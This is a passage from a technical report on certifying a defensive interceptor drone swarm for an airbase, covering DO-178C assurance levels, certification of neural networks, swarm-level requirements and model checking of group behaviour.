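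When engineers assign levels, they should therefore treat the 20 copies of a program as one function. If a mistake in that program could kill people, and nothing outside the program would prevent those deaths, the program stays at DAL A no matter how many interceptors carry it.

### Why neural networks don't fit

The software that classifies an object as "not friendly" will probably be a neural network, a program that learns from examples. In supervised learning, developers give it thousands of labelled pictures of drones, helicopters and birds, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until its answers match the labels. A large network has millions of weights.

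Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that tracing requirements to code fails because people can't interpret the weights. No particular group of weights implements the requirement to recognise a helicopter, so an engineer can't check that every requirement has its code, or look for code that serves no requirement.

Code coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because full coverage is far too easy to achieve. Every picture goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test, such as a photograph of an empty sky, can reach 100%. In hand-written software, an untested case often shows up as a line that never ran. But the network has no separate line of code for handling a helicopter seen from below in heavy rain, so the coverage figure is the same whether or not anyone tested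 that case.

More tests help only up to a point, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues more generally that no finite set of tests can certify a network over a large range of inputs, and that mathematical proof becomes impractical as networks grow. DO-178C can still show that the interceptor's computer does the multiplications correctly, but not that the network's weights are good.

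### Checking the data and the training

The proposed replacements move much of the checking from the code to the data and training. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, divides the work into six stages.

1. The team works out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. It turns them into requirements that someone can measure, such as the share of helicopters the network must recognise at 800 metres in rain.
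3. It collects data and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A set with 50,000 pictures of drones and 40 of helicopters would not pass.
4. It trains the network and records the choices made along the way.
5. It tests the network on data that the developers haven't seen. This is the counterpart of the independent check in DO-178C.
6. It installs the network in the system and checks that it still meets its requirements there.

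Each stage produces evidence and a piece of argument, which together form a safety case for the component. AMLAS suits the airbase well in this respect, because the network's safety case can form part of the swarm's. However, it has no assurance levels, so a team can't use it to decide how much more evidence a fatal mistake calls for than a minor one. It also covers only one component, and York's researchers deal with the complete system separately in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *System-level verification*, which recommends testing in the real world or in simulation, with formal verification as an alternative.

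EASA, the European aviation safety agency, uses the term *learning assurance* for similar work. The aim is adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. EASA wants developers to calculate a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data than on the data they have. Because this is difficult, the agency has supported a research project on methods for doing it.

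Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests going up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. In the first V, developers specify the data, train the network and test it on their own computers. In the second, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that it still gives the same answers. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is about this second task. The task matters for an interceptor because a small onboard computer may have to round off the weights, and the rounded network could classify a helicopter as a drone if the original only narrowly classified it correctly.

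All this evidence holds only for the conditions that the developers declared in advance, such as certain distances, kinds of weather and types of aircraft. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, says the agency treats these declared conditions as a substitute for tracing an answer to the rule that produced it. The developer can't do that tracing, but can show that the system was operating in conditions that the evidence covers. This seems reasonable for an airliner, but an enemy attacking the airbase has an incentive to look for conditions that the training data left out, and a new decoy or a coat of paint may be enough to create them.

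### How far the new rules have got

EASA had guidance for machine-learning software by late 2026, but its rules were still proposals. The guidance classifies AI by how much people delegate to it, as EASA (2026) explained to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI acts with little or no real-time human intervention. The March 2024 edition covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward.

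EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period ended in March 2026, and the agency had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

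The airbase swarm would nominally be at Level 2, because a supervisor watches it and can stop it. It is closer to Level 3 when an attack leaves the supervisor a few seconds to act, or when a unit has lost its radio link. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough without a workable role for that person.

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are writing a joint standard for learned software, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the industry expects authorities to accept that a developer who follows the standard has met the coming rules. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In the autumn of 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still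 listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

| | Status in late 2026 | Highest level | Systems that learn in use | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Published guidance | Has no levels | Not covered | Not covered, though a process called AERoS adapts it to swarms |
| EASA | Guidance published, newer draft and first rules not final | DAL C, at first | Not covered by the 2024 guidance | No separate method in the 2024 guidance |
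| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | DAL C | Excluded from the first edition | Not mentioned in the announced scope |

Excluding systems that learn in use makes sense for a swarm. If each interceptor went on learning after delivery, the base would soon have 20 different programs, and last month's tests on one of them would be weak evidence of how any of them behaves today. Reinforcement learning can finish before delivery, because developers can train a network by trial and reward in a simulator and then freeze it. That is a plausible way to teach units to divide up targets, but the first edition of the joint standard won't cover it. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

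The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, according to the committee's 2025 presentation. Airliner developers can turn to other guidance for these. At the airbase, both are among the main safety concerns, because the enemy will try to interfere with the swarm and the last safeguard is a person with a stop button.

The functions developers have tried so far are modest. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA have agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, but the function is at DAL D and the pilot can ignore it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies the process in the draft joint standard to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Both are useful trials of the assurance process,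 but neither function has to tell a friend from an enemy or deal with an opponent trying to fool it.

### Using a DAL C network in a DAL A function

The airbase needs DAL A for recognising friendly aircraft, but the guidance for neural networks only goes up to DAL C. The sharing rule might still allow a network to be used, because the limit in the joint standard applies only to the learned part of the system. A conventional check at DAL A could work alongside a network at DAL C.

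Suppose the base closes an area to all friendly and civil aircraft during an attack, and hand-written software at DAL A blocks any engagement outside it. While helicopters stay out of the area, an interceptor can hit one only if the area check and the network both fail. But if a helicopter enters the closed area by mistake, or to pick up a casualty, the area check will let the engagement go ahead. The network is then the only automatic protection left, and it has DAL C evidence for a DAL A job. The arrangement is therefore only as good as the closure. (A run-time monitor has the same weakness if it checks position but not identity.)

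EASA's position makes this arrangement even harder. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency won't lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. A developer would at least have to prove that the area check is independent, and on a strict reading the agency might refuse the combination altogether.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft guidance may offer another route by lowering the assurance level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The draft rules out this reduction for the most catastrophic failures, which include shooting down a helicopter, even if the interceptor saves lives on the base. This seems right, because the people on the base would get the benefit while the helicopter's crew carried the extra risk.

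For now, the strongest option is to require a person to approve each engagement that relies on the network, wherever there is time. Where there isn't, the safety case has a gap that no published civil method fills. Military authorities don't have to follow these civil documents and could accept the network, but they would still need other evidence that it recognises helicopters.

The table below applies these requirements to the airbase. It uses the levels from the hazard assessment, before any sharing between functions, and assumes that a neural network recognises the targets and that people wrote the rest of the software.

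| Function | Level | Evidence available today | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the three-part engagement rule | A | Tracing, MC/DC and independent checks under DO-178C | Proof that the "not friendly" input is correct |
| Recognise friendly and civil aircraft | A | Data records and test results from AMLAS or learning assurance, up to DAL C | An accepted method for DAL A or B, and results against decoys and unfamiliar aircraft |
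| Decide which unit pursues which attacker | A | DO-178C evidence for the code in one unit | Evidence of what 20 units do together, including where the debris falls |
| Keep the units apart | A | DO-178C evidence and flight tests with a few units | Evidence for crowded interceptions, and for faults that all the units share |
| Stay inside the permitted area | B | Tracing, decision coverage and boundary tests | Evidence that neighbours can't push a unit out, and that jamming can't falsify its position |
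| Obey the stop command | B | Tests of the code and of the radio link | Evidence for units that have lost the link, and for where a stopped unit comes down |
| Keep defending after a fault | D to A, depending on what else protects the base | Tests with single units switched off | Evidence that one software fault can't stop all 20 units |

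## Writing requirements for the group that can be checked

Much of the evidence still missing for the airbase concerns what the 20 units do together. Before anyone can gather it, someone has to write requirements for the group that a test can confirm or refute. For example, a tester can check "No more than two units shall pursue the same attacker", whereas "The swarm shall behave safely" specifies nothing to measure. However, engineers can't handle the pursuit limit the way they handle most aircraft requirements.

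### Why engineers can't simply divide a group requirement

Engineers usually start with a requirement for the whole aircraft and divide it among the parts. If an aircraft has to stop within 1,500 metres of landing, they might require a certain braking force from the wheels and a certain reverse thrust from the engines. Each supplier tests its own part, and the engineers can calculate from the results whether the aircraft will stop within that distance.

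A group can break a limit of two units per attacker even if each unit leaves alone any attacker that it knows two neighbours have already targeted. Messages take time to arrive, so a third unit can target the same attacker before it learns about the other two.

The usual process can easily leave out requirements for the group. For example, Giacomossi and colleagues derived five system requirements from their hazard assessment of a search swarm, and four concern the computers, monitor or messages of individual drones. The fifth requires the swarm to reassign tasks when a drone reports a fault, but it sets no time limit, so a swarm that took ten minutes to reassign them would still meet the requirement.

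Developers program individual robots but want a certain behaviour from the whole group, and *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that they often achieve this by trial and error. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, say that conventional methods work for specifying a single robot, but that specifying the behaviour of the swarm remains the open problem. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, say that emergent phenomena, by definition, cannot be reduced to the properties of the parts.

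Engineers can reduce some group requirements to rules for single robots. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) proves that robots arranging themselves into a pattern will never collide or lose touch with the group, whatever their starting positions, if each follows its local rules. However, those robots did not have to chase attackers.

A limit on the number of engagements can also be divided among the units. Suppose the pre-set limits allow a swarm of 20 units 12 engagements during an attack. The units could keep a shared count by radio, but a lost message might lead to a thirteenth engagement. The base could instead authorise 12 units for one engagement each and hold back the other eight. Each unit could then keep to its share without a radio, but if the attackers came from the side where the eight were waiting, the swarm couldn't use its full allowance.

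A *unit requirement* can be checked from one drone's record, whereas a *group requirement* needs the records of several drones together. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for surveillance swarms. Its group requirements concern counts, shared budgets, coverage of an area, and the order of events on different drones. One caps the swarm's total radio emissions, which can exceed the cap even when every drone stays below its own limit.

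### The six stages of AERoS

The most complete published process for group requirements is *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), from the universities of Bristol and York. It adapts AMLAS, York's method for learned components, to deal with emergent behaviour instead of learning. Its example is a public cloakroom in which robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

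1. **Scope.** The team describes the robots, the surroundings and the group behaviour it wants, and decides which safety requirements fall to the swarm. One hazard in the cloakroom is that robots block an important path.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into limits on things it can measure, such as collisions per day, and checks that they are the right limits.
3. **Data.** It decides what information each robot may use and what the tests must include. A cloakroom robot gets data from other robots only within 5 metres, and the team must repeat the simulations with failed communication.
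4. **Behaviour.** Developers look for rules for the single robot that produce the group behaviour. They can write the rules by hand, copy them from nature or let a program evolve them.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the group against the limits from stage 2. It might use simulation or real robots for motor faults, and a probabilistic model for how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the behaviour in the real robots, records where it expects reality to differ from the tests, and tests again in a place where it can shut down the whole swarm.

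In AERoS, developers propose rules for one robot, test whether the group meets its limits, and go back to an earlier stage if it doesn't. This avoids having to divide a group requirement among individual robots. Each stage also adds a piece to the safety case.

### What the cloakroom robots have to do

AERoS sets separate limits for a swarm without faults, a swarm with a stated share of faulty robots (*graceful degradation*), and the *worst case*. A large swarm needs all three because some robot will often be broken. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of a fault on a given day, all 100 will work on only about 37% of days, and a requirement for faultless operation would not cover the other days.

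| Measure | Without faults | Communication failed in 10% of robots | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact collisions (above 0.5 m/s) | Fewer than 1 a day | Less than 0.1% more | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Under 10% | Less than 10% more | Under 20% |
| Times robots come within 2 m of a person, per 1,000 seconds | Fewer than 10 | Less than 10% more | Fewer than 20 |

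The same increases apply when half the wheels have failed on 50% of the robots. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving.

These requirements are far more precise than "avoid collisions", but nobody could test the 0.1% limit. Suppose the healthy swarm has almost one high-impact collision a day, the most allowed. A 0.1% rise would mean one extra collision in about 1,000 days. Because collisions happen at random, it would take about 4 million days, or 11,000 years, to distinguish that rise from ordinary variation. Simulation is faster, but no simulator is likely to predict collisions to within 0.1%. The worst-case limit of two a day is much easier to test.

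Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the requirements through a review by an expert in safety-critical systems and a 3D simulation of their laboratory, which measures 4 metres by 4 metres. The simulation covered every requirement except the one for carrying devices that send people's locations to the robots. The paper gives no figures from the simulation runs and no worked example of the whole process.

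A room that small can't show much about a crowded event. For example, one requirement limits robots to 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a guest. A guest standing in the middle of the laboratory is less than 3 metres from every corner, so the robots would always have to move slowly, and the simulation would never show one approaching at speed and braking in time.

### Eight requirements for the airbase

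The requirements below follow the same pattern. The numbers are illustrative, and each requirement applies to any swarm of 5 to 20 units. The range matters because the swarm shrinks during an attack as interceptors destroy themselves, and *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) warns that a property proved for *n* robots may not hold for one more or one fewer.

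| | Requirement | Condition | Can one unit check it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two units come within 20 m of each other in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements | No faults | **No.** It can measure only its own distance to neighbours it detects |
| 2 | The same, in fewer than 2 in 1,000 engagements | Links lost in 50% of units | **No** |
| 3 | Units leave the permitted area less than once in 10,000 swarm-hours | All | Yes, for its own exits |
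| 4 | No more than two units pursue the same attacker for longer than 1 second | No faults | **No** |
| 5 | Every attacker in the area has a unit pursuing it within 3 seconds, while units remain | Links lost in 10% of units | **No** |
| 6 | Within 1 second of a stop command, every unit with a link breaks off and turns towards its own landing place | No faults | **No.** It can check only its own response |
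| 7 | A unit without a link for 2 seconds breaks off and starts no new engagement | All | Yes |
| 8 | The swarm never exceeds the number of engagements that a person has set | Links lost in 50% of units | **No**, unless each unit has a fixed share |

**Area.** A unit can check requirement 3 only against the boundary in its memory, which may be wrong. In December 2024, drones collided and fell during a 500-drone light show in Orlando, and one seriously injured a child. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the operator found that the whole show was rotated 7°, which put the drones' boundary too close to the audience. These drones followed a script, but a swarm could have the same problem. At the airbase, a 7° rotation would move a point 2 km from the centre by about 240 metres, nearly half the 500-metre margin to the helicopter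 route. Someone therefore has to compare the loaded boundary with the ground before each use.

**Units per target.** Requirements 4 and 5 depend heavily on the radio. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six methods for dividing places to visit among simulated robots, under 24 kinds of imperfect communication. If a robot's message that it had finished a task got lost, another robot might repeat the task. When the methods planned ten tasks before the start, two gave workable and stable plans in every condition, while three others became unstable or failed as communication got worse. Earlier studies cited in the paper also found tasks that no robot took. If a requirement doesn't state how many messages may get lost, a swarm could therefore meet it on a quiet test range and fail it under jamming. The benchmark can't support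 requirements 1 and 2, because it assumes that messages for avoiding collisions may arrive late but never get lost.

**Stopping.** After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish than to pause the show. Requirement 6 therefore includes where each unit goes after a stop command. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) show how a stop command can itself create a group hazard. In their hypothetical swarm of 100 floating robots, a stop message sends every robot to one area of the harbour for collection. They consider harm from single robots and harm from the swarm separately, and warn that the robots could damage boats by gathering in one place. Interceptors carrying explosives shouldn't all return to the same spot.

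Requirement 7 covers units that lose their link and can't receive a stop command, but it leaves the defence open to jamming. It also doesn't guarantee requirement 8, because a unit that has lost its link can start an engagement in the 2 seconds before it has to break off, and the other units may not receive notice of it.

Checking the six group requirements after a flight requires combining the records of all the units, but an interceptor that hits its target destroys its own record. It would have to send its data before impact, over a radio link that may be failing. Kekatos and colleagues recommend reporting "unknown" when data are missing, since missing data from a unit are not evidence that it followed the rules. During flight, units can estimate some features of the group by exchanging messages. *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) does this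 for features such as the position of the swarm's centre, and gives a confidence level for the result. This is less helpful for requirement 4, where an error of one unit can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

### Where the limits come from

The best way to justify a limit is to start from the harm that people are prepared to tolerate. The Norwegian aviation authority (CAA Norway) does this for collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Its *AltMoC to SORA Step 9* assumes that a collision kills everyone on board, which means 500 people on an airliner or 5 on a small private aircraft. One airliner collision per billion drone flight hours and one small-aircraft collision per 10 million would then each cause an expected 5 deaths per 10 million hours.

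The airbase could justify requirement 1 in a similar way. Suppose that 1 in 100 approaches within 20 metres ends in a collision, and that 1 in 100 collisions kills someone on the ground. The risk per engagement is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

At 1,000 engagements a year, that is one fatal accident in 10,000 years. Both factors of 1/100 are guesses that the base would have to replace with measurements. But close approaches, unlike deaths, are common enough to count in trials.

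Engineers can then use physics to derive a requirement for each unit. If two interceptors fly towards each other, each at 75 m/s, their closing speed is 150 m/s. If they need 0.8 seconds to detect each other and turn away, they must begin doing so at least 120 metres apart, so each unit must be able to detect its neighbours at that distance.

Field data can test a limit, though people may disagree about what the data show. JARUS assumes that a drone leaves its flight area about once in 1,000 flight hours. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), by the Dutch association of professional drone operators (DCRO), uses members' records going back to 2011 and puts the rate nearer once in 100,000. DCRO's members would benefit from looser rules, and presumably few of their drones were pursuing targets. Even at the lower rate, one drone in a swarm of 20 interceptors would leave the area about once in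 5,000 swarm-hours, twice as often as requirement 3 allows.

An official limit for one aircraft isn't enough to set the limit for a swarm either. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Containment requirements* sets three levels, the strictest of which requires fewer than one exit per 10,000 flight hours. A swarm of twenty units that only just met this limit would produce about one exit every 500 hours it flew.

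The cloakroom limits have a weaker basis. Abeywickrama and colleagues considered the hazards, what they could measure, and which thresholds were realistic for their robots. Choosing realistic thresholds makes a requirement achievable, but a limit the robots can meet may still be too loose to protect the people around them.

### Passing every requirement and still behaving badly

The requirements for a cloakroom with 100 robots allow nine to be stationary at any time, each for up to 100 seconds. All nine could stand in front of the fire exit without breaching either requirement. Hunt and Hauert list blocked exits among the group hazards of warehouse robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), later work from Bristol, reports breaches of its requirements in simulation and on real robots, and proposes a beacon to keep robots away from the fire exit.

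The airbase requirements have similar gaps. If units swapped targets every half second, no attacker would have three pursuers for longer than a second, and each attacker would always have at least one. The swarm would meet requirements 4 and 5 without intercepting anything. Requiring units to stay on each target for a minimum time would prevent this, but it could also keep a unit on the wrong target when the attackers split up.

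A more serious gap is that none of the eight requirements concerns where debris falls. The swarm could keep its units apart, stay inside the area, obey every command and still drop an attacker's warhead on the town. Comparing the requirements with the hazard list would reveal this omission, because the list includes debris on the town, but it wouldn't reveal a hazard that the team never listed. To find those hazards, someone who didn't write the requirements should watch simulated attacks that the swarm has passed and look for anything they would not accept over a real town. Each objection becomes a new requirement, and the team has to test the whole set again because a rule that fixes one behaviour may change how the units react to one another.

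## Proving group behaviour with mathematical models

Simulation shows how a swarm responds only to the attacks a team has run. Model checking is a way to cover the rest. An engineer writes a simplified description of the swarm, called a *model*, and a program searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks a requirement. If the search finishes without finding one, the requirement holds for every possible sequence of events in the model. If the program finds one, it prints the steps that led there, called a *counterexample*.

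### Searching every state

A very small model is enough to show that the airbase's limit of two pursuers per attacker can fail when a message arrives late. The model has one attacker and three units, and a unit may set off unless it has heard from two neighbours that are already pursuing. Each unit is either waiting or pursuing, and a pursuing unit's message has reached neither of the other two units, only the first, only the second, or both. Each unit therefore has five possible states, and the group has 5³ = 125.

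The program starts with all three units waiting and tries every possible next step, then every step after that. It soon finds the violation, in which the third unit sets off before the second one's message arrives. Flight tests might never show this if messages arrived quickly during the tests, but a complete search can't miss it.

If the engineer changes the model so that messages arrive instantly and units act one at a time, the swarm can reach only 7 states, and none of them has three pursuers. The rule and the requirement are the same as before, but the result changes because of an assumption about the radio.

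Engineers usually write requirements for a model checker in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "There are always at most two pursuers" is a safety property, so a single moment with more than two pursuers violates it. "Every attacker eventually has a pursuer" is a liveness property. To show that a swarm violates it, the model checker has to find a loop that the swarm could repeat for ever while an attacker has no pursuer. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a swarm that took an hour to react would still satisfy the property. Checking the airbase's 3-second limit requires a model with clocks.

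### How the states multiply

A model of the whole airbase swarm would be much larger. Suppose it divides the airspace into 100 squares and gives each unit four modes, such as patrolling, pursuing, returning and stopped. One unit then has 400 possible states, and 20 units together have 400²⁰, or about 10⁵².

Because the units are identical, it often doesn't matter which of them is in a particular state, so the model can record only how many units are in each of the 400 states. Leaving out the positions and counting only how many units are in each mode can make the model much smaller still.

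| Units | Tracking every unit | Counting units in each state | Counting units in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 million | 11 million | 20 |
| 5 | 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 56 |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 286 |
| 20 | 10⁵² | 7 × 10³³ | 1,771 |

A program that examined a billion states a second would need about three hours to track five units. For 20 units, it would need 2 × 10¹⁷ years, even with counting. Practical tools can be faster because they process large sets of states together, but they have a very large gap to close.

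A hundred squares are also far too coarse. If the permitted area is 4 km across, each square is 400 metres wide, so the model can't show whether two units are within 20 metres of each other. Squares of 20 metres would raise the total for 20 units to about 10¹⁰⁴, and that still leaves out height and speed.

At the other extreme, a laptop could search 1,771 combinations in an instant. A model of that size can show whether all 20 units might return to base at the same time, leaving it undefended, but not whether any of them collide, because the model doesn't include their positions.

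### A flocking rule that loses robots

Much of the research on checking swarms has used one simple example, the *alpha algorithm*, which is meant to keep a group of robots together using only radio contact. Each robot drives forward and counts the neighbours within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round. When the count recovers, the robot turns left or right at random so that the group doesn't clump together.

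In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) wrote this algorithm in temporal logic, along with two properties that the group should have. The first is that every robot is in contact with another robot infinitely often. The second is that, from some moment on, every robot has at least *k* neighbours. They point out that a swarm could satisfy the second property even after splitting up. With *k* = 4, for instance, 20 robots could form four groups of five, with no contact between the groups.

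The paper is mainly about writing the properties down. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) searched for violations of the first property. Their model has two or three robots on a small square grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. The number of states ranges from 40,000 for two robots on a 5 × 5 grid to 2.8 billion for three robots on an 8 × 8 grid.

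With three robots, the search found a failure. Two robots travel north, one behind the other, while the third heads south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. The two in front don't react because they still have each other as neighbours, and one neighbour is enough when α is 1. The failure occurs even though all three robots follow their instructions perfectly. Raising α to 2 or doubling the radio range still left failures.

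The algorithm's developer already knew about this weakness and had designed an improved version. The search is still good evidence for the method, because it found a fault that exists only in the group and needed just three robots to show it.

With two robots, the result depended on how the model handled time. The robots could lose each other for good if they moved in turns or at different rates, but they always regained contact if they moved at the same moment. Dixon and colleagues had expected different rates to be the realistic assumption, since real robots have no common clock. They came to prefer simultaneous movement because real robots check for neighbours several times during each move and so react almost together.

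That reasoning would be harder to defend for the airbase. Jamming could delay a message to one unit by a second without affecting its neighbour, and a unit flying at 75 m/s covers 75 metres in that time. A safety case should give the results for several timing models and justify ignoring any that fail.

Some searches check many equivalent states separately. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) describes the other robots' positions relative to one reference robot rather than to the grid, so a group heading north and the same group heading east count as one state. For three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, this cut the search from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. It also raised the largest grid they could check from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16.

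The shortcut works because an empty grid with wrapped edges looks the same from every square. The airbase doesn't have this symmetry. Under the shortcut, a formation over the runway and the same formation over the town would count as one state, so the model could not represent where the units are allowed to fly.

### Counting robots instead of following them

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher checked much larger swarms, of 100 to 500 robots, using a model that counts the robots in each of five modes. The robots look for food, grab it, carry it home, return without any, or rest.

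This model also includes probabilities, so the program can calculate how likely an outcome is as well as whether it is possible. In one version, with 100 to 200 robots, the probability was 0.99 that at least 10 robots would always be searching for food after the first 2,000 seconds. A similar calculation could give the airbase the probability that at least five interceptors remain free for new attackers.

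The model is much less suitable for studying rare coincidences. Its robots have no positions and never need to avoid one another. At each step, the model also calculates how many robots should change mode and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose each of the 20 interceptors has a 1% chance of starting a pursuit in any given second. The average is 0.2 interceptors per second, which rounds to zero, so in a model like this none would ever start. If the interceptors choose independently, the real chance that two or more start in the same second is about 1.7%. A collision could begin with such a coincidence, so results from a counting model are better evidence about how many interceptors are available than about how far apart they stay.

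### Putting movement back into the model

In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) argue that some group behaviour comes from how robots move through space and time, so a model without physical movement may miss behaviour an engineer needs to find. They use *hybrid automata*, which combine modes with quantities that change smoothly, such as position and speed.

A unit that moves smoothly has infinitely many possible positions, so the program can't check them one by one. It instead calculates, for each successive fraction of a second, a region that is certain to contain every position the unit could reach. If none of these regions touches a forbidden state, the requirement holds for the period covered. If one does, the result may be a false alarm, because the regions also include positions the unit can't reach. Some safety monitors make similar calculations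 in flight.

Schupp and colleagues applied this to robots that learn to flash their lights together without a leader. When one robot flashes, the others move forward in their own cycles. Even such a simple group is hard to check, because the combined model grows exponentially with the number of robots.

A carefully chosen grid is often more practical. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) models five wheeled robots whose paths cross on a 50 × 50 grid. The model skips the time between events, such as a robot entering a new square, so a complete search of a safe set-up covered only about 16,000 to 21,000 states. With ten robots on paths within a 50 × 50 area, the search covered 434,615 states. With more robots or longer paths, it ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 GB.

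In one unsafe set-up, which is particularly relevant to a swarm of identical units, all five robots had the same speed and maximum waiting time. Their speed was less than half the limit, but they kept arriving at crossings together, and the search found a collision. It found no collisions in three other set-ups where the robots had a mixture of speeds and waiting times. Twenty interceptors with the same program would probably have the same settings, unless the designers varied them.

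Trinh and colleagues also give conditions for the grid to match the real movement. Each square must be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2, or two robots could pass through each other between steps without this appearing in the model. A robot must take longer than two sensor scans to cross a square, so that its information about obstacles is never too old.

For an interceptor one metre long, the first condition allows squares about 0.7 metres wide. At 75 m/s it would cross one in 9 milliseconds, so the second condition would require more than 200 scans a second. If the engineer checks for a separation of 20 metres instead of physical contact, each unit can be treated as a block 20 metres wide. This allows squares 14 metres wide, and about 11 scans a second would be enough. It could therefore be easier to prove that the units stay 20 metres apart than that they never touch, even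 though the first is the stricter requirement.

The exact wording of a property also matters. Trinh and colleagues wanted all the robots to reach their destinations, but their formula is true if at least one sequence of events gets them all there. For the airbase, a proof of that kind would show only that it is possible for the swarm to intercept every attacker, which could be true even if the swarm usually failed.

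### Proofs for any number of units

The airbase requirements apply to any swarm of 5 to 20 units. Checking each size separately would take 16 searches, and the largest would be far too big to complete. One proof covering all sizes would make these searches unnecessary.

No program can produce, for every possible system, either a proof that covers every group size or a counterexample. This makes the general problem *undecidable*, as Apt and Kozen (1986) established in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*. Roughly, a large enough group of simple units can imitate any computer program, with the units serving as its memory. A method that settled what groups of every size can do would therefore also settle whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

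The problem becomes decidable if the units communicate in simple enough ways. One example is a ring of identical units that pass a single token around, with each unit acting only when it holds the token. Checking a few small rings can then give the answer for rings of every size. But if the token can carry even one bit of information, such as a yes or no, the problem is undecidable again. Another decidable case is a crowd of identical units that interact only in pairs and can't tell one another apart. Interceptors that broadcast which attacker they have chosen fit neither case.

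The airbase's main obstacle is the size of the search, not undecidability, because its swarm never has more than 20 units and checking a finite model always gives an answer in principle. A proof that covers every group size could still be the quickest way to avoid that search.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) proves group behaviour for robots running the alpha algorithm. The method follows a few robots individually and merges all the others into one imaginary robot. The model records which states contain at least one merged robot, but not how many. If a requirement holds in this model, it holds for a swarm of any larger size. If it fails, it may still hold in a real swarm, because the imaginary robot can do things that no real group could.

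When the program finds a failure, it looks for a *cutoff*, a group size beyond which extra robots no longer change the result. For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, with α set to 2, the cutoff was three. Three robots can lose contact permanently, so any larger group can too. Dixon and colleagues' searches had left open whether extra robots might fill the gaps and keep the group together. Finding the cutoff took about 9 minutes, and checking three robots took about 15 seconds. A direct search with seven robots ran out of time.

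The method has two serious limits. A cutoff doesn't always exist, as the same researchers' earlier paper, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), also points out, so the program may search forever. More importantly for interceptors, the method can't handle collision avoidance, and the robots in the model can share a square. A proof of this kind might cover how units stay in contact, but the airbase would need other evidence that they won't collide.

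### Proof by parts

Another way to avoid the huge combined search is to prove properties of each unit separately and then combine the results. In this method, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each unit's proof relies on guarantees about how the others behave.

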